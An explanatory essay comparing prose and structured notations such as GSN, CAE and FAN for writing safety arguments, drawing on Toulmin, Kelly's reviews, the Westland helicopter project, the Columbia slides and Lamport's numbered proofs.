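# Narrative prose and structured notation in safety arguments

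## What is a safety argument, and in what forms can it be written?

A safety argument is the reasoning that links evidence about a system to the claim that it is safe enough to use. It is the core of a safety case, which documents the argument and evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. Safety cases are now widespread in the rail, car, nuclear, aviation, medical, oil and gas and defence industries, according to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025).

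ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the UK Ministry of Defence's online guidance for staff who buy and manage equipment, gives an often-used definition of a safety case. It is a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", and it must make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for the safety of a system "for a given application in a given environment". The last phrase matters because safety depends on how and where a system is used. For example, a forklift truck that is safe in a warehouse is not safe on a motorway.

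A safety case may be a few pages long for low-risk equipment or very large for a nuclear licence. The ministry therefore distinguishes the safety case, the whole collection of documents, from the safety case report, which summarises the arguments and evidence at a milestone such as the start of trials. ASEMS instructs staff to keep trying to refute the argument while the system is in service, and it accepts "not safe enough" as a valid conclusion.

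### The parts of an argument

The rest of this section uses a short example argument from Holloway's *Safety Case Notations*, about a control system for which analysts had listed three hazards, H1, H2 and H3. The argument is that the system is acceptably safe because its designers have eliminated each hazard or made it rare enough, and because they developed the software with the degree of care that the hazards require.

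A claim is a true-or-false statement that the argument is meant to establish. "The control system is acceptably safe" is the top claim here, and "H2 is rare enough" is one of the subclaims below it. Evidence is the material that supports the lowest claims. For H2 it is a fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it and estimates how probable they are. An inference step is the move from evidence or supporting claims to the claim above them. One such step goes from the fault tree to the claim about H2, and another goes from the claims about the three hazards to the claim that all of them are under control.

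Context is the information a reader needs to interpret a claim, such as what "acceptably safe" means, which list of hazards the writer used, and what limit applies to a catastrophic hazard (in the example, a probability of one in a million per year). An assumption is a statement that the argument takes as true without support. The control system argument depends on a large assumption, that the list of hazards is complete. If there is a fourth hazard, the system can be dangerous even if every claim about H1, H2 and H3 is true.

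Much of this vocabulary goes back to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who argued in *The Uses of Argument* (1958) that formal logic is a poor model for most of the arguments people make. *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence* (Verheij, 2009) explains his six elements through Toulmin's own example. The claim is that Harry is a British subject, and the datum is that he was born in Bermuda. The warrant is the rule that justifies the step from datum to claim, here that people born in Bermuda are generally British. The backing supports the rule, here with the nationality statutes. Because the rule has exceptions, the claim needs a qualifier, "presumably", and a rebuttal, which lists the circumstances that would defeat it, such as Harry's parents having been foreigners or Harry having become an American.

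Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra, in *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, translate four of Toulmin's six elements into the terms of safety engineering. The claim remains a claim, the datum becomes evidence, and the warrant and backing together become what they call the argument. Their scheme has no equivalent of the qualifier or the rebuttal. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, calls Toulmin's continuing influence unfortunate. He argues that Toulmin had in mind disputes in fields like ethics and aesthetics, where people may not agree even on the premises, and gave up logic's separation of the reasoning from the subject matter. Rushby wants safety engineers to adapt classical logic and keep that separation.

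### Two notations: GSN and CAE

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is the most common notation for safety arguments. It originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, and the Safety-Critical Systems Club now publishes its rules as the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). A GSN diagram consists of shapes connected by arrows, and each shape contains a short text. GSN has six core shapes.

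| Element | Shape | What it holds | How to word it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | One statement with a subject and a verb |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | The reasoning that connects a goal to the goals below it | A brief description of the approach |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence | A noun phrase, since it asserts nothing |
| Context | Rounded box | A definition, or a document that the reader needs | A noun phrase or a short sentence |
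| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement that the writer deliberately leaves unsupported | A full sentence |
| Justification | Oval marked J | The reason for including or wording a goal, or for choosing a strategy | A full sentence |

Two kinds of arrow join these elements. SupportedBy, with a solid arrowhead, may run from a goal to another goal, a strategy or a solution, and from a strategy to a goal. InContextOf, with a hollow arrowhead, may run from a goal or a strategy to a context, an assumption or a justification. The core rules permit no other connections. A strategy cannot point directly to a piece of evidence, for instance, so the writer has to put a claim between them that states what the evidence shows. No goal may support itself, even through a chain of other goals. A context or an assumption applies to the element it is attached to and the whole argument beneath it, while a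 justification applies only to the element itself. A hollow diamond under a goal marks a line of argument that the writer has not developed.

Strategies are optional. Where two goals sit directly beneath a third, SCSC reads the diagram as asserting that the truth of the lower two is enough to establish the upper one. Adding a strategy explains how, without changing what the diagram asserts. SCSC also states that GSN documents an argument somebody has put forward, and that using it does not make the argument true.

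Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) comes from Adelard, a company associated with City University in London. It has three kinds of node, and Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* gives examples of each. A claim is a statement that a reader can assess as true or false, such as "Unit testing is complete". An argument node describes the approach to supporting a claim, such as considering the subsystems one at a time. An evidence node refers to a report or a design document and usually summarises it. A claim may rest on subclaims, on an argument node or directly on evidence. Adelard recommends the argument node but lets writers omit it where the intended readers would find the step straightforward. CAE has no separate shapes for context and assumptions. Writers put context into the text of the claim, and Bishop and colleagues allow an assumption to serve as evidence.

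Visually, GSN and CAE differ mostly in their shapes and in the direction of their arrows, which in CAE point from the support up to the claim. Rushby finds a more substantial difference in emphasis, with CAE users concentrating on justifying each inference step, sometimes at length, and GSN users relying more on the argument's overall structure.

One of Adelard's standard patterns for a single argument step establishes that a system has some property by showing that every component has it. This can work for the claim that a piece of software will never raise a runtime error, but not for the claim that an aeroplane is safe, because an aeroplane with safe wheels, a safe rudder and safe wings can still be unsafe. The pattern therefore includes a justification for the step, called a "side-warrant", which states the conditions under which the step is sound.

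### The range of forms

GSN and CAE are two of many options. The Ministry of Defence describes GSN and a simplified related notation in ASEMS's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, and adds that a safety case built by another method is not necessarily inferior. Holloway wrote the control system argument in five kinds of text, and the fragment about H2 alone shows how they differ.

In free prose it might read: "H2 is under control, because the fault tree analysis puts its probability below one in a million per year, and that is the most we accept for a catastrophic hazard." Structured prose keeps ordinary sentences but makes the writer label the parts: the *claim* is that H2 is under control, the *evidence* is a fault tree analysis, the *justification* for relying on it is the agreed limit. A numbered outline strips the sentences down further and uses indentation to show what supports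 what:

- Claim 1.2: H2 is rarer than one in a million per year.
  - Justification: this is the limit for catastrophic hazards.
  - Evidence: fault tree analysis.

Holloway also used a two-column table modelled on a school geometry proof, with statements on the left and reasons on the right. Line 1 gives the probability of H2, with the fault tree as the reason. Line 2 gives the permitted limit, which comes from the agreed targets. Line 3 is the conclusion that H2 is under control, with lines 1 and 2 as the reasons. Readers of the outline have to compare the probability with the limit themselves, but the table includes that step as line 3. The last of the five versions resembles a program in LISP, with claims, contexts and evidence nested in brackets.

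In GSN, the same fragment is a rectangle for the claim with a circle below it for the fault tree. A notation can also be plain text, and *The Friendly Argument Notation (FAN)* (Holloway, 2023) defines one with a grammar as strict as GSN's. The writer types "believing" followed by the conclusion, "is justified by applying" followed by the reasoning, and "to these premises" followed by the premises. An optional "unless" introduces defeaters, which are statements that might lead a reader to reject the conclusion. A text without premises is not valid FAN. Structured notation is any set of rules that requires a writer to label the parts of an argument and show how they connect, whether in a diagram, a table or text.

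Symbolic logic is the form furthest from free prose. Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* gives the example of an aircraft's thrust reversers, which must not operate in flight. An engineer can write that requirement as a sentence or as ¬on_grnd ⇒ ¬threv_en ("if not on the ground, then thrust reversers not enabled"), but someone still has to explain in words what the symbols mean.

Changing the form of a safety argument does not by itself fix gaps in its content. None of Holloway's five text versions includes the assumption that the list of hazards is complete, though any of them could have included it. Rushby reproduces a GSN version of nearly the same argument, which includes the assumption in an oval marked A.

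In a frontier AI risk report, a company that builds the most capable AI models argues how large the catastrophic risk from them is. Anthropic has committed to publishing one every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company chooses the report's format, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in February, uses prose with numbered claims as headings.

### "Formal" and "rigorous"

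People who recommend notation often call it more formal than prose, and Graydon separates three things that the word can mean.

A notation can be called formal because it has rules of syntax, which fix what may connect to what, or because it replaces words with symbols. GSN and CAE are formal in the first sense but not the second. Their boxes hold ordinary language, which can be vague, so a diagram can obey every rule about arrows while a sentence in one of its boxes has two meanings.

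Finally, "formal" can mean that the reasoning is deductive, so that true premises guarantee a true conclusion. In inductive reasoning, true premises make the conclusion likely, but new evidence may still overturn it. An argument in plain English can be deductive, as in "all men are mortal, Socrates is a man, so Socrates is mortal". Holloway notes that safety arguments are rarely if ever deductive. In a typical one, the premises are "the analysts looked for hazards competently" and "every hazard they found is under control", and the conclusion is "every hazard is under control". An accident caused by a hazard nobody had found would refute that conclusion, even if both premises were true. A writer can make the argument deductive by changing the first premise to "the analysts found every hazard", but Graydon replies that this only moves the uncertainty to the new premise, which nobody can prove.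 Neither GSN nor CAE requires deduction, although SCSC's phrase "sufficient to establish" might suggest it. Their boxes and arrows usually hold inductive arguments.

Rigour is a separate matter from all three. A safety argument is rigorous, in the sense that matters for comparing formats, if it meets four conditions:

1. The writer states every inference step.
2. Someone other than the writer can check each step.
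3. The writer states how strongly the support bears on the claim.
4. The writer raises the serious objections and answers them.

The last two conditions correspond to Toulmin's qualifier and rebuttal, which Bishop and colleagues left out of their translation. None of GSN's six core shapes represents either. SCSC has since added an optional extension for arguments about confidence and another for counter-arguments, and FAN has its "unless" clause. A prose writer can include both the qualifier and the rebuttal in one sentence, but can also forget them.

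A rigorous argument can still fail, since a reader who can check each step may find that one is wrong. Holloway calls an argument "cogent" if it justifies believing its conclusion to the required standard of confidence. The H2 fragment is neither rigorous nor cogent as it stands. It states its step, and a reader with the fault tree could check it. But it does not give the margin of error on the estimated probability, which matters a great deal when the limit is one in a million. It also does not consider whether a single event, such as a fire, could cause several of the failures that the fault tree may treat as independent.

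## What do engineers say prose hides, and how would notation expose it?

The argument about H2 is a few lines long, so a reader who knows what to ask can find its gaps in a minute. The engineers who promoted notation were worried about gaps in full safety cases, which may run to hundreds of pages. Tim Kelly of the University of York set out their reasons for not relying on text alone.

In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, Kelly (2003) reports that the argument was often missing, based on safety cases he had reviewed and discussions with other practitioners. A report would contain hundreds of pages of fault trees and failure tables but hardly explain how they supported the claim of safety, so readers had to guess at the reasoning. Standard headings such as "System Hazards" and "Risk Assessment" do not prevent this, because a writer can fill in every section without arguing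 that the system is safe.

Where there was an argument, it could be hard to follow. Kelly reprints an anonymized passage from a real industrial safety case. It carries forward some assumptions from section 3.4 of one document, turns to hazard 17 in section 5.7 of another, and ends by noting that operating limits "will need to be introduced" for test operation while engineers gather more data. Kelly objects to the poor English and to the cross-references, which interrupt the argument. His main objection is that with free text, nobody can be sure that developers, assessors and regulators understand the argument in the same way.

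He also prints a short textual argument that he considers clear, in which physical barriers and a protection system meet a requirement for several layers of protection, with a pointer to the evidence for each. He sees problems when text is the only medium for a complex argument, and when the engineers who have to write it are not good writers.

According to the University of York's *The Goal Structuring Notation*, a summary of the research behind GSN, industry relied almost exclusively on narrative text before GSN. The York group first tried to apply Toulmin's scheme directly, but engineers needed several levels of detail, so the group added ideas from a branch of software engineering that breaks goals into subgoals. By about 2013, Adelard was reporting that 75% of British military aircraft had a GSN-based safety case. Prose persisted elsewhere, and Rushby (2017) observed in a talk that industrial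 assurance cases, the broader category that includes safety cases, usually took a free form.

The complaint is much older than safety engineering. In *Elements of Logic*, an early nineteenth-century textbook, the logician Richard Whately wrote that "a very long discussion is one of the most effectual veils of Fallacy". He had seen a long argument that potatoes are not a cheap food. The writer had carefully calculated the yield per acre of potatoes and wheat, the loss in bran and the cost of grinding, but had slipped in an unsupported assumption that potatoes contain a tenth of the nourishment of bread. A review journal known for its scepticism accepted the conclusion. Whately explained that true premises do not strengthen an argument that contains a false one, but they do make the false one harder to notice. He added that writers normally leave out steps that are too obvious to state, so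 a dishonest writer can leave out the weakest step without raising suspicion.

His remedy was to take one step out of the discussion and write it down by itself, with its premises and conclusion. GSN and CAE in effect do this in advance for every step. But the remedy doesn't require a diagram, and a diagram with several hundred boxes still amounts to a long discussion.

### How the rules of GSN are meant to expose gaps

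A goal must state a claim, so "Hazard 17" can be a heading in a report but not a goal. If Kelly's extract had been written in the notation, it would have needed a goal such as "Hazard 17 is under control during test operation", with support for that claim. The obvious support, that operating limits are in place, was not yet true. In prose, the writer could mention the limits without making a claim about the hazard.

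A well-formed statement can still be false or useless. SCSC warns against writing "all hazards have been mitigated" when the team has dealt only with the major ones, and against "some hazards have been identified", which is true but useless. A word's meaning can also change between levels of a diagram. If "software" means everything on the computer in one goal and only the application in the goal below, evidence about the application will appear to support a claim that also covers the operating system.

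Notation also makes unfinished work visible. Each branch of a GSN diagram should end in evidence, so a goal with nothing beneath it stands out, and a program can search for such goals. This works only for goals that somebody has drawn, so it does not reveal hazards that nobody thought of.

GSN also has a place for each inference step. In SCSC's example, a writer claims that an industrial press is acceptably safe and supports this with the claim that a safety cage surrounds the motor, clutch and drive belts. Even if both claims are true, a reader cannot see why the second establishes the first. SCSC adds a strategy, to argue over all the identified operating hazards, and then a goal about one of those hazards, that the drive machinery could trap an operator's hands. The cage supports that goal. With these steps written out, the reader can see that the cage deals with one hazard and that the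 writer still has to deal with the rest.

Strategies are optional, however, so the unrepaired diagram is legal GSN, and somebody has to notice that the gap is too wide. Writers can also put a statement in the wrong shape. SCSC gives the example of "System has no common mode failures" (no single cause can disable several components at once) written in a context box, where it looks like background information. If it were in an oval marked A, a reader would see that it is an assumption nobody has supported.

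Links between the parts should also help when something changes. A safety case written before a system enters service rests on predictions, so parts of it will almost certainly need revising. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, Kelly and McDermid describe a "ripple effect", in which one change makes others necessary. They argue that engineers struggle to trace this effect through poorly structured documents. In their method, the engineer puts a cross on the element in doubt and follows the arrows to the goals that rely on it. If operating records contradicted the failure rates in the fault tree for H2, the engineer would go from the fault tree to the claim about H2, then to the claim about all the hazards, and finally to the claim that the control system is safe. The engineer then repairs the argument and checks whether the repair has damaged anything else.

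Kelly and McDermid acknowledge that text-only safety cases contain the same relationships as their diagrams, though the text seldom shows them as clearly. The diagrams also leave things out. The arrows of the argument do not show when one piece of evidence depends on another, as when a fault tree takes its figures from a table of component failures. Unstated assumptions are a bigger problem, because an engineer can cross out an assumption only if someone wrote it down. In Kelly and McDermid's example, the safety argument relies on train drivers reacting to a warning buzzer in the cab, but if it sounds too often they may learn to cancel it by reflex.

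The last proposed benefit is reuse. Kelly and McDermid, in *Safety Case Patterns*, note that engineers already copy text from one safety case to the next, sometimes into a setting where a critical assumption no longer holds. The engineers also keep no record of where a faulty argument has spread. A pattern is a GSN diagram with blanks, with notes on when to use it and when not to. One pattern argues that a system is safe because each of its safety-related functions is safe. A writer who uses it must also claim either that the functions are independent or that their interactions are harmless.

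Another pattern sorts hazards into intolerable, tolerable and negligible. Its notes include a warning that the argument can miss a hazard if the three definitions leave a gap between them. Kelly and McDermid think this kind of reuse requires a clear representation. GSN provides one, but a structured prose template could include the same blanks and warnings.

### Kelly's method of review

Reviewers too often have to perform what SCSC calls "industrial archaeology", digging the argument out of the document before they can assess it. Several rounds of comments may then go on presentation alone. The GSN standard recommends a staged method, which Kelly first published in 2007:

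1. **Comprehension.** The reviewer identifies the claims, strategies, assumptions, context and evidence. SCSC expects this to take little effort if the argument is in GSN.
2. **Well-formedness.** The reviewer looks for faults of structure, such as circular support, claims without support, and fragments that connect to nothing. Software can do part of this.
3. **Expressive sufficiency.** The reviewer decides whether the writer has explained enough for a fair assessment, and may ask for a missing definition or strategy.
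4. **Criticism and defeat.** The reviewer asks whether the premises, taken together, are strong enough to support the conclusion.

The reviewer then audits the evidence, checking that each cited document exists and shows what the writer claims. If an argument fails one step badly, SCSC advises the reviewer to stop there, since they may otherwise mistake an unclear argument for a weak one.

The fourth step requires most of the engineering judgement. Tests on an earlier version of a program may not be relevant to the current one. Two analyses that seem to confirm each other may share the same flawed model. An argument may cover only some of the known hazards, or meet its target by so small a margin that a minor correction to the evidence would overturn it. The reviewer also has to look for facts that would break an inference even though its premises are true. SCSC's example is the inference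 that a driver doing 80 mph is breaking the speed limit, which fails if the road is private. A diagram of that argument would not prompt the reviewer to ask whether the road is private. SCSC accepts that this kind of criticism takes extensive knowledge of the field, so notation mostly saves labour in the first three steps. Whether reviewers spend the saved time on the fourth is an empirical question.

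### One argument in three formats

The control system argument began as a York diagram, and Kelly and McDermid include an early version in their work on patterns. Holloway, who prefers text, rewrote a later version in prose. His drafts contain a few apparently accidental errors, so they provide a small test of what each format reveals.

The first half of the argument covers the hazards. Formal verification, a mathematical check of a design against its specification, shows that H1 cannot occur, and fault trees show that H2 and H3 are rare enough. The second half covers software integrity levels, which grade how demanding the development process must be. The team developed the primary protection system to level 4 and the secondary one to level 2.

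In the free prose version, the opening sentence describes the identified hazards as "eliminated or sufficiently mitigated". The second paragraph repeats the claim but replaces "eliminated" with "identified". Taken literally, the new sentence means that every identified hazard has been identified or mitigated, which is true of any system. The outline avoids this slip because it states the claim only once, as Claim 1.1, and uses indentation to show what supports it. This advantage is real but limited, because if Holloway had written the wrong word in Claim 1.1, or in a GSN rectangle, the claim would still have been grammatical and in the right place. Only a reader who thought about its meaning would have caught the error.

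The two-column proof of the same half runs to eight lines, here slightly shortened:

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | H1 is eliminated | Formal verification |
| 2 | H2 is rarer than one in a million per year | Fault tree analysis |
| 3 | The limit for a catastrophic hazard is one in a million per year | Agreed targets |
| 4 | H2 is mitigated | Lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | H3 is rarer than one in a thousand per year | Fault tree analysis |
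| 6 | The limit for a major hazard is one in a thousand per year | Agreed targets |
| 7 | H3 is mitigated | Lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | All identified hazards are eliminated or mitigated | List of hazards, lines 4 and 7 |

Line 8 does not cite line 1, so as written the conclusion about all three hazards rests on two of them. The prose version avoids this fault by naming H1, H2 and H3 together. The numbered references made this mistake possible for Holloway, but they also make it easy to find. Someone who knows nothing about control systems can see that line 1 never appears in the right-hand column. In GSN, the same omission would leave the H1 goal unconnected to the claim above it, a fault that reviewers look for in the second step of Kelly's review. The omission could also mislead an engineer who later found an error in the formal verification, because tracing the references from line 1 would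 suggest that no other claim was affected.

A separate three-line proof joins the two halves. Its last line, that the control system is acceptably safe, cites the claims about hazards and software but not the definition of "acceptably safe" mentioned at the top of the proof. An unused definition is as easy to spot as an unused line. Citing it would not help much, though, because all of Holloway's versions mention a definition but none states it. A reader therefore cannot tell whether handling the hazards and following the right software process are enough to make the system acceptably safe.

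The proof does best on the integrity levels. In the prose, the primary system meets "the required" level 4, and the word "required" stands in for a whole premise, that the hazards call for level 4 and nothing higher. The outline drops even that word:

- Claim 1.2.1: Primary protection system developed to level 4.
  - Evidence: Process evidence of level 4.

To get from "developed to level 4" to "developed to the appropriate level" in the proof, Holloway had to add a line stating that level 4 is what the hazards require. He added a matching line for the secondary system. SCSC discusses a GSN diagram with the same two protection systems and remarks that a reader could reasonably question the allocation of levels. That reader would have to think of the question unprompted, whereas a reader of the proof finds the premise in a numbered line. On this point, a purely textual format did better than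 an outline modelled on GSN. The benefit seems to come from having to state every premise, not from boxes and arrows.

None of the formats exposed the largest gap, the missing premise that the list of hazards is complete. In the proof, this premise would clearly belong among the reasons for the last line, but that line looks finished without it. SCSC's introductory example includes the assumption "All credible hazards have been identified", but no rule of GSN requires it.

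### What users said on the Westland project

Kelly reports that companies using GSN understood safety arguments better and agreed on them sooner, but he gives no figures. The York summary cites a single paper for the benefits that users experienced, *Turning Up the HEAT on Safety Case Construction* by Chinneck, Pumfrey and Kelly. It describes a project at Westland Helicopters to replace a helicopter's mechanical flight controls with electronic ones. The team had at most two months to issue a preliminary safety case, which sets out the planned argument before most of the evidence exists.

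One person wrote most of the safety argument. The top levels came easily, but within weeks the writer was stuck on how to connect them to the evidence. Others then joined, and the team looked for ideas in argument patterns and published safety cases. Over the next two weeks, they expanded 8 basic diagrams into 26 fuller ones. The patterns helped mainly near the top of the argument, while the team learned more from the wording of real safety cases when working on the lower levels.

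The claims about the hazard log, the running record of known hazards, show how the argument grew. The first diagram supported the claim "Hazard Log requirement satisfied" with one item of evidence, little more than the log's existence. The second made three separate claims: that staff had started the log, that they maintained it correctly, and that they used it to assess risk throughout the project. The third divided the claim about correct maintenance into four further claims, about matters such as who could change the log and who had to sign off an entry, and added an audit report. The team thought that just pointing to the log would have satisfied the letter of the defence standard but not its spirit.

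Chinneck and colleagues presented all 26 pages of diagrams to Ministry of Defence representatives in 30 minutes. They reported that reviewers could easily see what had changed since the last meeting, and that the team felt less likely to overlook parts of the argument. Both technical and non-technical readers complimented the main author on how easy the document was to read. The team concluded that reviewing a text document in this way would have been "virtually impossible".

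The paper also reports difficulties. In one diagram, a goal about safety after a single failure was placed to the left of a goal about safety in normal operation. Position has no meaning in GSN, but a reviewer read from left to right and objected that the argument put the less important matter first.

This is good evidence that engineers can build a large safety argument in GSN under time pressure and that the people who receive it may like it. It is much weaker evidence that GSN is better than prose, because nobody wrote a prose version for comparison and Kelly, one of the paper's authors, helped to develop the notation. The sudden progress came when the writer got experienced help, patterns and published examples at the same time, so it can't be credited to the notation alone. The finished document also included a discussion in prose after each fragment of the diagram.

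Kelly's main worry was that the people involved would understand the argument differently. The compliments don't settle this either, because people can find a document easy to read and still each take a different meaning from it, as the objection about reading order suggests. Thirty minutes for 26 pages is about 70 seconds a page, so the argument may have been clear, or nobody may have had time to criticise it. The paper does not report how many errors the reviewers found or missed. When Holloway wrote his five versions in 2008, he knew of no experiment that had adequately compared formats, and he thought one would be very difficult to design.

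## How can prose be rigorous without notation?

Holloway, a researcher at NASA, wrote the control system argument as text partly because he found GSN diagrams confusing, or at best unappealing, and struggled to produce them. He accepted that diagrams are probably easier for people who prefer pictures to words, but he wanted something for everyone else. He also argued that lawyers and philosophers depend on careful reasoning as much as anyone, and do nearly all of it in ordinary prose. Researchers in both fields have tried diagrams for decades, but few of their colleagues have adopted them. Court opinions, legal briefs and works of philosophy still consist of paragraphs, often with many footnotes.

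Holloway agreed that a writer can hide a bad argument in prose, but denied that this has to happen. The clearest and most convincing safety case he and his colleagues had audited was the prose case for a nuclear waste repository in Switzerland's Opalinus Clay.

The comparison with law and philosophy is only partly fair to safety engineers. A legal brief goes to an opponent who is paid to find its weakest step, and a philosopher's argument may attract hostile replies for decades, whereas a safety case may get one reviewer with a deadline. Lawyers and philosophers also spend years learning to write arguments, while Kelly complained that many engineers who have to write safety cases are not good writers. Law and philosophy show that prose can carry a demanding argument, but the rigour may owe a lot to the writers' training and the scrutiny of their opponents.

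Holloway ended by predicting that the safety community would eventually settle on a text-based notation as its main medium, with diagrams as an aid. This hasn't happened yet. Nine years later, Heavner and Holloway (2017) noted in *Assurance Arguments for the Non-graphically-inclined* that researchers still often used graphical notation. By 2023 Holloway knew of at least five organisations that used his text notation FAN internally, but their work is confidential, so outsiders can't tell how well FAN works for them. New text notations are still appearing, including one for describing arguments in general that Wells and Snaith present in *A Notation for Declaratively Describing Arguments*. Text is still a major medium for safety arguments, but mostly without the notation Holloway expected. Rushby's remark about free-form industrial cases suggests that plain text stayed in use.

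### What sentences can express

GSN's core arrows can express only support and context. English has "because", "although", "unless", "provided that" and many other connectives, and each expresses a different relation between two statements. For example, suppose engineers have bench-tested a pressure tank's relief valve 3,000 times, and it opened every time. They want to claim that it will fail to open less than once in a thousand times.

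Writers first need to explain why the tests support the claim: "A valve that failed once in a thousand times would have only about a 5% chance of opening 3,000 times in a row." A GSN writer could put this sentence in a justification oval. If the writer just draws an arrow from the claim to a circle marked "Bench test results", the reader has to work out whether 3,000 tests are enough.

Now suppose some of the evidence counts against the claim. The engineers might write: "Two valves of the same model stuck at a coastal site last winter. We give these failures more weight than the bench tests, because our tank will also stand in salt air and the tests used clean air." In core GSN, a solution can only support a goal, so the two failures have no proper place. The optional extension for counter-arguments provides one, but an arrow still can't show which evidence matters more, or why.

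A reader may object that the coastal valves were badly maintained. The engineers can answer in the next sentence: "Both valves were a month overdue for greasing, but valves at inland sites have gone a year without grease and still opened." They can then qualify the original claim: "The valve is therefore reliable enough for inland sites, but we do not yet know whether it is reliable enough for this one."

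All of these sentences would fit inside GSN shapes, but the shapes are meant for short texts, and a diagram that held the whole passage would still be a page of prose. However, the engineers could also have written prose that left all of this out, such as "The valve is reliable, as our tests show."

### The Columbia slides

When the space shuttle Columbia launched in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, a team of engineers had to judge whether the damage was dangerous, and they presented their analysis on PowerPoint slides made by Boeing. On 1 February the shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts.

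The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reprints one of the slides with comments by Edward Tufte, a Yale expert on presenting information. The slide is titled "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". The engineers were using a model called Crater to predict damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, and "conservatism" meant that Crater had predicted more damage in tests than occurred. The slide spread 11 simple sentences over several levels of bullet points. The last line, at one of the lowest levels, gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 cubic inches in the tests. The foam was 640 times larger than anything in the test data (later analysis reduced this to 400 times).

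The reassuring reading of this slide depends on an inference that nobody had written down: "Crater overestimated the damage from small pieces of foam, so it will also overestimate the damage from a piece 640 times as large." When the inference is written out, a reader can ask what justifies the "so", and the slide gives no justification. Tufte suggested "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models" as a better title.

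Although several of the bullet points were complete sentences, the slide lacked the words that would have connected one point to the next. Its wording was also vague. Tufte counted five uses of "significant" or "significantly", with meanings that ranged from "detectable" in a test of little relevance to enough damage to kill everyone on board. The "it" in "it is possible at sufficient mass and velocity" meant damage to the tiles.

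The Columbia Accident Investigation Board could easily see how a senior manager might read the slide without realising that lives were at stake. The Board had repeatedly received slides from NASA instead of the technical reports it expected, and it saw this as an example of the agency's "problematic methods of technical communication". Tufte, in *PowerPoint Does Rocket Science and Better Techniques for Technical Reports*, adds that a second review group reached the same verdict in 2005. He complained that bullet lists in later NASA slides showed "effects without causes, actions without actors", and wished that the engineers "would just write sentences, with subjects and predicates". For NASA's estimates of shuttle risks, however, he recommended a large, detailed table with a column of comments explaining each number.

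A well-written report probably would not have saved the crew. Managers had refused the engineers' request for images of the wing, and the engineers who ran Crater were new to the job. The first briefing took 40 minutes, but mission managers heard it as a three-minute item. The board also concluded that the fatal hole was in a carbon panel on the front edge of the wing, so a better slide about tiles would not have revealed it. Tufte lists other possible reasons for NASA's reliance on slides, such as bureaucratic rules and a "pitch culture". A critic quoted in *Five Experts Dispute Edward Tufte on PowerPoint* replies that writers lose track of causes on paper just as often. The board's findings give this some support, since the board criticised many of NASA's written hazard reports for relying on subjective words such as "believed".

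The slide is weaker evidence against GSN than against bullet points, because a GSN arrow shows what supports what and the slide's indentation did not. A GSN writer would also have had to state a goal such as "Crater's predictions are conservative for this foam strike", which a reviewer could have challenged. But if the writer had then placed a circle marked "Test data" under that goal, the diagram could still have left out the difference in size.

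### The reply from mathematics

Mathematicians write their proofs in prose and expect more certainty than safety engineers do, which might seem to support Holloway too. Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, thinks writing proofs this way is a mistake. In *How to Write a Proof*, Lamport (1993) proposed using a hierarchy of numbered steps instead, and he returned to the subject two decades later.

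Lamport (2012) argues in *How to write a 21st century proof* that a reader of a prose proof often can't tell whether a sentence states a new fact or justifies the previous one. The reader also may not know which earlier facts a new one follows from, or how long an assumption remains in force. Lamport's solution is to number every step, give each a reason that names the facts it uses, and end with the statement to be proved.

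His example is a four-sentence proof from Michael Spivak's *Calculus*, a textbook known for its rigour. The theorem is that if a function f has a positive slope everywhere in an interval, then f is increasing on that interval. Spivak begins, "Let a and b be two points in the interval with a < b", and ends by showing that f(b) > f(a). When Lamport numbered the sentences and tried to justify them, he got stuck on the first, because an interval may consist of a single point. He also noticed that Spivak never explains why the last line proves the theorem. Lamport's repaired version runs roughly as follows, where f′(x) is the slope of f at x:

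1. It is enough to take any two points a < b in the interval and prove that f(b) > f(a). *Reason:* the definition of "increasing".
2. At some x between a and b, f′(x) = (f(b) − f(a)) / (b − a). *Reason:* the Mean Value Theorem.
3. f′(x) > 0 for every x between a and b. *Reason:* the theorem assumes this.
4. (f(b) − f(a)) / (b − a) > 0. *Reason:* steps 2 and 3.
5. Therefore f is increasing. *Reason:* b − a is positive, so step 4 gives f(b) > f(a), and step 1 does the rest.

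Step 2 still has a gap, because the Mean Value Theorem applies only to continuous functions. Lamport fills it with three smaller steps underneath: f has a slope at every point from a to b, so it is continuous there, so the theorem applies. A reader who is satisfied with step 2 can skip them. He argues that in ordinary prose, each added detail makes the main argument harder to follow, so writers have a reason to leave details out. Whately made a similar complaint about long discussions.

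Spivak's theorem is true, though, and trained mathematicians easily supply the missing steps, so the example shows that good prose can hide gaps, but not that the gaps lead to false results. In *Making Math More Rigorous*, Lamport (2022) cites evidence that about a third of published mathematics papers contain significant errors, but he doesn't show how many of these errors a numbered format would have prevented. He reports that he once rediscovered an error in a textbook proof only by writing the proof out in his format. A mathematician who tried to repeat this at first missed the error, and found it only when typing up the proof for Lamport to read. Lamport concludes that structure makes it possible to avoid errors, but that doing so still takes hard work.

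Few mathematicians have taken up the proposal. In his note on *How to Write a 21st Century Proof*, Lamport recalls that the audience for his second talk was much calmer than the first, but still not ready to try the method. He says mathematicians object that structured proofs are too complicated, that they don't explain why a result is true, and that a proof should be great literature. He calls these objections emotional. The second objection deserves more credit, since a referee made a version of it about one of Lamport's own papers. The referee found the long proofs "very tedious" and could not tell the routine steps from the surprising ones. Another referee called the hierarchy "very helpful", but wanted a brief description of the idea at the start of each long proof. Lamport now recommends prose sketches alongside the numbered steps, at any level of the proof.

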